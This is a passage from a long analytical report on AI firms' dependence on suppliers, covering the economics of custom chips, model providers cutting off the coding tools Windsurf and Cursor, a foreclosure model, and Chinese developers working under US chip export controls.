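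3. A physical-design team turns the description into an exact layout of transistors and wires. Many firms hire Broadcom for this, partly because it already has designs for difficult components such as high-speed connections. The team then sends the layout to the factory, a step known as tape-out.

4. TSMC makes a set of masks, which work like stencils, and uses ASML's machines to print the circuits on silicon wafers, one layer at a time. This takes months.

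5. After testing, a packaging plant mounts the working chips next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data much faster than ordinary memory.

6. Engineers run real models on the first samples, look for faults and finish the software. If the samples work, the factory starts volume production and other manufacturers build the servers.

OpenAI and Broadcom went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from OpenAI's models, but that covers only the first three steps. Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* quotes Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, as saying that a company starting now would not "see silicon for three years". Google's 15 months included manufacture and deployment, but the first TPU was much simpler and used ordinary memory. A firm that starts a chip only after losing its supplier will probably have to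 wait well over a year for it.

### When a custom chip pays for itself

In the simplest case, a firm that designs its own chips breaks even once its savings on them add up to the cost of the design. Suppose that designing one generation, including software, costs $1bn and that an Nvidia processor sells for $40,000. Nvidia's margin implies that it spends about $10,000 on each processor. If the firm pays the same for manufacturing and another $10,000 per chip to its design partner and for other expenses, it saves $20,000 per chip and breaks even after $1bn / $20,000 = 50,000 chips.

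This assumes that the two chips do the same amount of work. If the custom chip is slower, the firm needs more of them, and each one also needs electricity, cooling and space. The number of Nvidia processors that the firm must replace to break even is

N = D / [P + h − (c + h) / r]

D is the design cost, P is the price of an Nvidia processor, c is the cost of a custom chip, h is the lifetime cost of housing and powering either one, and r is the work a custom chip does as a fraction of the work an Nvidia processor does. The results below also assume that h is $10,000.

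| Work done by a custom chip (r) | Cost of replacing one Nvidia processor | Saving | Processors to replace before breaking even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30,000 | $20,000 | 50,000 |
| 80% | $37,500 | $12,500 | 80,000 |
| 70% | $42,900 | $7,100 | 140,000 |
| 60% | $50,000 | None | Never |

The bottom row illustrates the main argument for staying with Nvidia. Axios notes that Nvidia's processors are so powerful that their total cost of ownership, which includes buying and running them, can still be lower than a custom chip's. In the example, a custom chip at half the price saves nothing if it does only 60% of the work. A firm can avoid this problem by using its chip only for tasks the chip does well, which helps explain why so many custom chips were first used to run models or rank posts.

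Large cloud companies can recover the design cost quickly. Jassy told investors in October 2026 that Amazon installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, according to 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. That is about 2.3 million a year, although the figure probably includes Nvidia chips. If all of them were custom chips and each did 70% of the work of an Nvidia chip, Amazon would break even in about a month. A start-up that needed only 20,000 processors would lose money even if its chip matched Nvidia's.

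The calculation leaves out the effect on Nvidia's prices. Rasgon told Axios that a buyer wants an alternative when negotiating with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A firm that spends $20bn a year on Nvidia's processors would save $1bn from a 5% discount, enough to pay for the design in the example. The chip would have to be good enough for Nvidia to believe the firm might use it widely.

### Cost, shortage and fear of refusal

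The evidence that these programmes began as a way to save money is strongest for Google. In 2013 it was trying to avoid a large bill for conventional processors, and it deliberately kept buying GPUs for training. Jouppi and colleagues gave this account four years later, but the design of the first TPU fits it well. The chip could only run models, not train them, so it would have been little help if Nvidia had stopped supplying Google.

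Amazon's stated reason is also cost. In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy said he expected Trainium to save tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending. He also expected running models on it to raise the operating margin by several percentage points compared with using other companies' chips. Jassy had an incentive to give shareholders an optimistic estimate, but Amazon planned about $220bn of capital spending for 2026, and even a saving of $20bn a year would easily justify the programme.

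A shortage of chips is a plausible second reason for firms to design their own. Customers had reserved a significant part of the supply of Amazon's Trainium4 about 18 months before Amazon expected the chip to be widely available. OpenAI wanted more capacity, lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). A firm with its own design can order chips directly from a factory instead of waiting for a share of Nvidia's supply.

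In 2024 Alvin Nguyen, an analyst at Forrester, told Sloan that less powerful custom chips could also use less specialised production lines with shorter waits. This advantage has shrunk as custom chips have become more advanced. TSMC makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, and the chip needs the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory. Custom chips can help a firm get supply sooner, but they do little to relieve the overall shortage.

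There is little sign that these five firms feared Nvidia would refuse to supply them. Their silence is weak evidence, since they all still need its processors, but their actions also suggest they weren't worried. OpenAI signed its Ohio lease, which ties the site to Nvidia's AI hardware, two months after unveiling Jalapeño. A company that expected Nvidia to refuse to supply it would probably have tried hard to avoid that condition, though Nvidia's financial guarantee may have left OpenAI little choice. Jassy said in October 2025 that Amazon was still buying "a lot of Nvidia" (CRN, *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*).

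Nvidia also has good reason to keep selling. Hyperscalers provide 52% of its revenue, and refusing one of them would drive that customer to use more custom chips. Google sells TPUs in direct competition with Nvidia, yet was among the first to receive Vera Rubin. Besanson's model suggests that a supplier gains from shutting out customers when it can win their business downstream, but Nvidia earns most of its money from hardware. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models, which would give it a larger interest downstream but nothing comparable to ChatGPT or Gemini.

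Chinese developers have much more reason than American ones to fear being refused chips, because US export controls have already cut them off from Nvidia's best chips and pushed them towards Huawei's. For American firms, high prices and late deliveries are more realistic worries. "Reducing dependence" can mean getting a better price, so it is hard to separate from cutting costs as a motive. Google and Amazon would almost certainly have built their chips even without any fear of depending on Nvidia. OpenAI probably would have too, given how much it expects to spend on running models. The evidence on Microsoft and Meta is thinner, but Meta's stated aim of efficiency and its continued purchases from Nvidia are also consistent with building chips to cut costs.

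### Dependence on TSMC and memory makers

A firm that replaces Nvidia's processors with its own still needs most of Nvidia's suppliers. It depends on TSMC for most manufacturing and packaging, and on SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron for high-bandwidth memory. Samsung also makes advanced chips for other companies, and Axios reports that Anthropic has discussed a chip of its own with Samsung. All of these manufacturers need ASML's machines.

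Nvidia has a strong position with these suppliers. Its supply commitments rose from $279bn to $390bn in November 2026, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia currently spends about $29bn a quarter on the products it sells, so the commitments equal more than three years of that spending, although sales are growing fast. Suppliers may therefore have already promised Nvidia much of the capacity that custom-chip designers need. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) links Amazon's plan to sell Trainium outside its own cloud at the end of 2027 to capacity at TSMC.

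TSMC is in some ways a safer supplier than Nvidia. It does not sell its own AI chips or develop frontier models, so it has little to gain from weakening a customer. But it is harder to replace. A buyer unhappy with Nvidia can try AMD's chips, TPUs or Trainium, while a firm that has designed a chip for TSMC's most advanced process would have to redo much of the physical design to switch manufacturers. An earthquake or a war in Taiwan could stop production of Nvidia's processors and most of the custom alternatives at once.

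Custom chips also make companies dependent on their design partners. Broadcom helps design chips for Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the designs include its own components. A customer that leaves has to replace those components and repeat much of the testing, so Broadcom can ask for better terms on the next generation of chips. Amazon is less exposed because it owns a chip designer, Annapurna Labs.

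Companies that buy custom chips from a hyperscaler risk depending on a competitor. Nvidia does not compete seriously with Meta in AI models or advertising, but Google competes with it in both. Meta now runs models on Google's TPUs in its own data centres. Google would find it harder to take back those chips than to end a cloud rental, but Meta still depends on Google for software updates and the next generation of TPUs.

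## Coding tools that lost access to models: Windsurf and Cursor

Unlike a chip supplier, which can delay the next delivery, a model provider can switch off a product that customers are already using. Windsurf and Cursor make code editors in which programmers ask an AI model to write and change software. Both resold models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell competing tools, Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's access to its models in June 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would end Cursor's. Each provider acted because a competitor was buying, or had just bought, the company it supplied.

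### Windsurf in June 2025

In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3bn. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May, Cursor and other popular coding tools got direct access but Windsurf did not, The American Bazaar reports. In early June, Anthropic also cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now published by its later owner, Cognition.

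Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, but not enough at such short notice. It stopped including the Claude 3 models for free and trial users, and charged a quarter less for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to encourage people to switch. It also let users connect their own Anthropic accounts by entering an API key, a secret code that Anthropic issues to account holders. Windsurf then sent requests through those accounts, and Anthropic billed the users directly. Anthropic was therefore still willing to serve Windsurf's users, but they had to pay separately for something their subscription used to include.

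Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf. He thought it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity, which new infrastructure from Amazon would ease.

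Later events support Kaplan's order of importance. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf collapsed in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. By 16 July, two days after Cognition announced its purchase, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The change of buyer explains this timing much better than any capacity Anthropic may have gained in those six weeks.

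Windsurf released its first family of coding models, SWE-1, in May 2025, a few weeks before losing access to Claude, so the cut-off did not cause it to start training models. Under Cognition, it continued with SWE-1.5, which started from another developer's open-weight model.

### Cursor from August to December 2026

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of control, meaning a change in who owns the customer. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it was giving the maximum notice under the contract, 76 days. It would not supply new models in the meantime, including Astra, its next major release.

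OpenAI's stated reason was distrust of Elon Musk's companies. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition* (Hart, 2026) describes the first dispute as over a data licence and the second as over xAI's use of OpenAI's model outputs. The second complaint is about distillation, and a coding tool would be a convenient place to do it because very large numbers of programmers' requests and model answers pass through the tool.

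OpenAI's actions only partly fit this worry. Withholding Astra kept its most valuable outputs away from SpaceX, but OpenAI chose to keep supplying the older models for the longest notice period the contract allowed. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that programmers could also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own keys. Some outputs would therefore still have passed through software that SpaceX owned. IDC emphasises the competitive benefit to Codex instead. The keys were an imperfect substitute, however. Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026) reports that several of Cursor's most convenient features depend on access that Cursor itself arranges.

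The planned cut-off never fully happened. OpenAI extended the November deadline without setting a new one, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). On 3 December, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the two companies had signed a new deal. By then Cursor was called Grok Build.

| | Windsurf | Cursor |
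|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Competitor buying the customer | OpenAI (reported) | SpaceX (completed) |
| Notice | Less than a week | 76 days |
| What the supplier withheld | Claude 4 from launch, then most Claude 3 capacity | New models at once, the rest from 12 November |
| Alternatives | Users' keys, other hosts, Gemini | Users' keys, Claude, Grok and Cursor's own models |
| Outcome | Direct access again within six weeks | Deadline extended, then a new deal |

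The new deal makes it less likely that OpenAI mainly wanted to weaken a Codex competitor, since it could have done that by letting the contract end. The right to cancel also gave OpenAI leverage to ask for stricter terms. Cancelling and then negotiating is consistent with wanting better protection, but also with wanting more money.

### Cursor's 5% figure

Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic, Hart reports. If that is right, the cut-off would have been a small problem. The figure comes from Cursor alone, and Truell had good reason to reassure customers.

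"Traffic" could also mean several things. Cursor's autocomplete feature sends a small request whenever it suggests the next few lines of code, while a programmer who asks for a whole feature may start an hour of work. Suppose 80 of every 100 requests are for autocomplete, which runs on Cursor's own model, and the other 20 are larger jobs, 5 of which go to OpenAI. OpenAI would then handle 5% of all requests but 25% of the larger jobs. By August, Cursor was also offering Grok to all its users, so OpenAI's share may have been higher a year earlier.

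OpenAI had little money at stake in either case. Cursor's annualised revenue was about $2bn in April 2026. If Cursor had passed all of that on to model suppliers, a 5% share for OpenAI would have been $100m a year and a 25% share $500m. OpenAI's total annualised revenue was approaching $50bn by September, so those amounts were roughly 0.2% to 1% of its sales.

Truell's figure is plausible, since Cursor also had Claude, Gemini, Grok and its own models. But SpaceX thought OpenAI's models were worth a new contract, and some customers probably chose Cursor because it let them switch among all the leading models.

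### When a provider gains from treating a customer badly

Besanson's model of foreclosure describes this kind of relationship, in which a provider competes with its own customers. The provider moves first, setting the price of access and the quality of service that each application receives, and the rivals decide whether to take part. The applications then decide how much to invest in their products and what to charge, and consumers choose among them. The quality of an application is

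Q = α · q + (1 − α) · e

where q is the quality of the model service, e is the developer's own work on the product and α is the weight of the model service, which Besanson puts at 0.7 to 0.8 for coding. Worse service hurts a rival directly by lowering q. It also reduces the rival's sales, which makes further work on the product less worthwhile, so e falls as well.

A provider can give rivals slower or more limited service, and if its assistant chooses tools for the user, it can steer people towards its own tools. It can also keep its best model from rivals, as when Anthropic withheld Claude 4 from Windsurf and OpenAI withheld Astra from Cursor.

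Discrimination is profitable when the provider earns more from customers who move to its application than it loses in access revenue. Claude Code shows how much this depends on the provider's own market share. It launched in May 2025 and had 54% of the market for AI programming tools by the following spring, according to Besanson. The calculation below applies the condition given earlier to both points in time. It uses the paper's baseline values for the access price (0.15), the probability that a rival is active (0.5) and the rivals' responsiveness to quality (0.5), with α at 0.75. The provider's margin of 0.4, the rivals' 5% share each and their service quality of 0.8 are illustrative.

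| Share of the provider's own tool | Gain from customers won | Access revenue lost | Does discrimination pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.047 | No |
| 54% | 0.083 | 0.047 | Yes |

When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, Claude Code had been on general sale for only a few weeks, so Anthropic's position was much closer to the first row. It had little to gain immediately from taking Windsurf's customers, though it may have been thinking about later years. The better explanation is that Anthropic wanted to keep Claude from OpenAI, which is also the reason Kaplan gave. Two months later, Anthropic went further and withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude.

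By 2026 the incentive was much stronger, but it still depended on how easily rivals could leave. If their responsiveness to quality rose from 0.5 to about 0.9, the lost revenue would cancel the gain even with a 54% share.

A two-period version of the model adds switching costs. In the first period, rivals pay to fit their products to the provider's AI model, and the provider treats them as well as it treats itself. In the second, it lowers the quality of their service until they are indifferent between staying and leaving. For example, if a rival would earn $100m with another provider but would have to spend $30m to switch, the first provider can worsen its service until the rival earns only $70m. A rival that expects this may never enter the market.

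The length of notice affects how hard it is to switch. With less than a week's notice, Windsurf could not find enough Claude capacity elsewhere at a reasonable price, even though other companies were selling it. Cursor had 76 days and already offered several alternatives, so it could have moved most of its users with much less disruption.

Neither episode fully fits Besanson's model, because both suppliers refused service instead of lowering its quality. With the model's baseline values, the revenue lost from each further cut in quality grows without limit as quality approaches zero, so the provider would always do better to serve its rivals badly than to stop serving them. Refusal suggests a motive that the model leaves out, such as distrust or fear of distillation.

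The assumption of a single provider also fits Cursor poorly, because its users could choose another model from a menu. If OpenAI's service got worse, many of them would switch to Claude without leaving Cursor, and Codex would gain little. Truell's 5% therefore weakens the foreclosure explanation too, because OpenAI had less to gain from refusing to supply a company that didn't rely on it much.

The part of the model that covers withheld AI models has a different weakness. It measures exclusivity by the share of paying customers who cannot use the provider's best model. That measure works for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about a dozen partners in April 2026, partly because of its ability to find security flaws. But if OpenAI sells Astra to everyone except Cursor, the measured exclusivity would be close to zero, because Cursor is only a tiny share of customers.

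Worse service is harder to detect than a refusal of access. In early 2026 developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had gotten worse, and some suspected that Anthropic was moving computing capacity to newer models. Anthropic denied this. Besanson notes that ordinary capacity limits could produce the same pattern, and proposes comparing identical requests sent through a provider's own product and its public API at the same time of day for several months. Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than it gave Cursor.

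### Composer

Cursor released Composer, its first in-house model for general coding work, in October 2025, almost five months after Windsurf's cut-off and ten months before OpenAI's notice.

| Date | Model | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Composer | Cursor did not name the base model |
| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | The same base, with 20 times as much reinforcement learning |
| March 2026 | Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI |
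| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Trained by SpaceX's AI division together with Cursor |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | Joint work with SpaceX |

Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. A developer found the name in a model identifier within a day, and Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger then called the omission a mistake. Lee Robinson, another Cursor employee, said only about a quarter of the computing for the final model had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

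Even if Robinson's estimate is right, Cursor was still some way from being a frontier developer. Moonshot had designed the model and trained it from scratch on trillions of words, a stage that Microsoft needed years to learn. Cursor then trained it further on programming, including practice inside its own editor. This can produce a very good coding model, but it depends on someone else releasing a strong base model.

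Windsurf's experience may have encouraged Cursor to start. Cursor's leaders would certainly have noticed it, and by the autumn of 2025 Claude Code had made Anthropic, their main supplier, a serious competitor. But Anthropic was still treating Cursor well, and Cursor had been among the tools that offered Claude 4 on launch day. Cost was a more immediate problem. In the summer of 2025 Cursor changed its subscriptions to pass more of its model costs on to customers, and apologised after they complained.

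An in-house model could save Cursor a great deal of money. A coding agent might read 200,000 tokens and write 10,000 on a single task. At list prices, that task costs $1.25 with Claude Opus 4.8 ($5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written) and about 13 cents with Composer 2 ($0.50 and $2.50). Cursor's own cost would have been even lower, since Composer 2's prices include Cursor's margin. A saving that large would probably have justified Composer even if Cursor had trusted its suppliers completely.

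### The sale to SpaceX

Cursor needed much more computing capacity to train a frontier model from scratch. In April 2026 it agreed to a $10bn collaboration with SpaceX, which also received an option to buy Cursor for $60bn. Cursor said the purpose was to speed up its model training. SpaceX announced in June that it would use the option and pay in shares (Shah and Kalia, 2026).

Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code and Codex. SpaceX already had the Grok models and more than 700,000 processors, but few programmers used Grok, and Cursor had the customers it lacked. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* (2026) compares the purchase to how SpaceX lowered the cost of its rockets by making most of the parts itself.

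*SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported the first result in July. Musk described Grok 4.5 as comparable to Anthropic's Opus models but faster and cheaper. SpaceX charged $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, so the task in the earlier example would cost 46 cents. Grok 4.5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks in the company's own tests, but SpaceX did not claim that it beat its competitors' largest and latest models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

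Selling itself to a frontier developer gave Cursor a second way out of dependence, since it could not afford to own one. In Grossman and Hart's terms, its founders sold the residual rights over their company, and in return they no longer had to negotiate for models or processors. The purchase intensified the race by strengthening an existing frontier developer instead of adding a new one.

The sale also created the threat of a cut-off. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, and only the change of ownership allowed it to cancel when it did. Windsurf lost access to Claude because of a sale that never took place. An application firm that joins one model developer to secure its supply should therefore expect other developers to reconsider supplying it, which makes it more dependent on its new owner.

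SpaceX now has a choice like the one model providers face. It owns a tool that offers programmers competing models, and it could steer those programmers towards Grok. So far it has let them choose. The terminal version of Grok Build now also supports models from Anthropic, Google and several open-weight developers, according to AlternativeTo. Anthropic has kept supplying SpaceX with models, and it has an extra reason to stay on good terms with the company because it is a tenant of SpaceX's data centres.

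### Chinese open weights as a way out

Composer 2 shows how an application firm can reduce its dependence on model suppliers without a rich owner. Moonshot cannot withdraw Kimi K2.5, and many hosting companies can run it. If one raises its price, Cursor can move the same model to another. Switching costs are much lower than with Claude or GPT.

Moonshot keeps some control, though. It can decline to publish its next model, and Cursor's copy would then gradually fall behind. Kimi's licence also requires very large commercial products to display the model's name, although Moonshot said Cursor's use was authorised through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

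The US government could restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, even though the Chinese developer cannot withdraw them. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that build on these models, including Cursor's maker, Airbnb and DoorDash. They found that both start-ups and large companies were choosing the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models instead.

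These recommendations are not law and would not affect most commercial uses. But SpaceX is a major federal contractor, so it might have to keep any Kimi-based version of Composer out of its federal work. It could use Grok there instead. A start-up that built its product on Kimi to avoid American developers' prices might have to go back to buying from them.

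## Chinese developers under US export controls

Since October 2022 the US government has barred Nvidia and its competitors from selling their best AI chips to Chinese firms without a licence. As a result, the Chinese developers whose open-weight models helped Harvey and Cursor depend less on American suppliers lost a supplier of these chips. Nvidia wanted to keep selling and lobbied for permission, so offering to pay more would not restore a Chinese developer's supply.

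### The chip controls from 2022 to 2026

Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and designs chips, lost its American suppliers first. In May 2019 the US put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. A year later the US extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make with American equipment, and Huawei lost access to TSMC.

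The October 2022 rules covered all of China. They limited both a chip's speed and how quickly it could exchange data with other chips, which blocked exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips, and the US blocked those too a year later.

| Date | Change in US rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips for China |
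| November 2023 | Tighter limits, and a licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the US never enforced |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for foreign data centres that serve Chinese firms |

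The US has both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the agency's presumption that it would refuse sales of some advanced chips to China. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume its maker sold in the US, and a laboratory had to test every shipment (Federal Register, 2026). The US also collected a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the country.

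The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But China then restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4bn of these older chips to China in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but didn't explain why.

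### Limits on American models

Chinese firms also lost access to American models, by the suppliers' own decision. OpenAI had never officially offered its API in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking requests from there. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and refused to serve any company that is more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever the company operates. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

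Like Anthropic's rule, the chip controls apply based on a company's ownership. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence to receive advanced chips, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates that requirement to November 2023.

Losing access to American models probably did much less to push Chinese firms into building their own than losing access to Nvidia's chips did. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and others already had models when OpenAI tightened its block on China, and some quickly offered to help OpenAI's Chinese customers switch. Firms that lost access to Nvidia's chips had no alternative that was nearly as good.

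### Stockpiling, renting and smuggling

Chinese companies stockpiled chips while they could still buy them legally. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5bn of Nvidia chips, mostly for delivery in 2024. Tencent told investors that November that it had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations. A stockpile gives a firm time to find another supplier, but it loses value as newer chips appear.

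Chinese firms that could not legally buy newer Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts such rentals from 19 November 2026. It also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, but exempts American companies there.

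Under the new rule, a data centre needs a licence to give Chinese firms more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is low, at about 760 H100s. Data centres that were already above it have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

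Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, wrote that the quantity was still an open question after the hearing.

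### How DeepSeek trained with restricted chips

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business site 36Kr in July 2024 that its problem had never been money but the ban on shipping advanced chips. High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100 chips by 2021, which let DeepSeek start with more computing power than most Chinese start-ups could buy later. High-Flyer bought the chips before the controls, so the purchase is not evidence that it feared losing access to them.

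DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, the chips with deliberately slow connections. According to its technical report, the model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers to save memory and time. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data and limited how many servers each token could be sent to.

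The run used 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb applied earlier to Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half as many as for that model. The run took 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $5.6m. That figure covers the final run and excludes staff, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips.

The controls probably encouraged some of this work, especially the effort to get around slow connections. But cheaper training is valuable to every developer, and DeepSeek published its methods, so American firms with far more chips could use them too. The V3 cluster would be about 2.7 times the new limit on foreign data centres, so DeepSeek could not repeat the run abroad without a licence.

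### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei introduced its Ascend family of AI processors in 2018. The Ascend 910C, the version in many current Chinese data centres, has about three-quarters of the performance of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times the H100's performance. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) combines each chip's performance with the number produced and concludes that Nvidia makes roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei.

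Buyers of Ascend chips also need to use CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. Developers have had far less time to find faults in CANN than in CUDA. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. According to the article, Chinese developers would probably keep training on Western chips for at least a few years whenever they could get them.

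More recently, DeepSeek has done some of the software work itself. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools, including routines for multiplying matrices and for moving data between chips. One of the tools, TileLang, lets engineers write low-level code that they can adapt to several kinds of chip. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe this as an exchange between two firms that need each other, because DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to prove that its chips work. Shan and Patel already consider Huawei's software mature, and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

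### DeepSeek's move between chips

DeepSeek's first reported attempt to train a major model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use the chips after the success of its R1 model that January. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for R1's successor. It returned to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference, which means running a finished model for users. Inference is easier to start with because a slow connection or an unstable program can hold up a whole training run but disrupts only some users' requests during inference.

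DeepSeek announced on 1 December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). "Substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it. DeepSeek also published its production inference code, DeepInfer, which supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well.

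Requests contained about 98,000 tokens on average, and users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first word of an answer. But about 97.2% of the input was already in a cache of earlier calculations, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026). Programmers and AI agents often resend a long document or conversation with a short addition, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens for an average request.

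The cache explains the difference between the two speeds that DeepSeek gave for reading input. Each chip processed about 26,000 new tokens a second, and counting those already in the cache raises the rate to

26,030 / (1 − 0.972) ≈ 930,000 tokens a second

The lower number is a better measure of the chip's performance, while the higher one better reflects what DeepSeek can charge for. DeepSeek estimated its revenue at about 118 yuan (roughly $17) per chip per hour at off-peak prices. DeepSeek took these measurements itself over two hours of operation, but on paying customers' requests rather than in a laboratory test.

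The announcement concerned only running models for users. 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) summarises brokers' reports that describe Ascend chips taking on this work, which frees Nvidia chips for developing models. This lets DeepSeek train more without buying more Nvidia chips, but training still depends on them.

Other Chinese firms may be further ahead with domestic training. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also reports that Chinese chips have begun to power training runs. Neither account shows that domestic training is routine, and a run completed on Ascend can still be slower and more expensive than one on Nvidia's chips.

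### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, but has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 7% figure is an estimate from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, by Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI.

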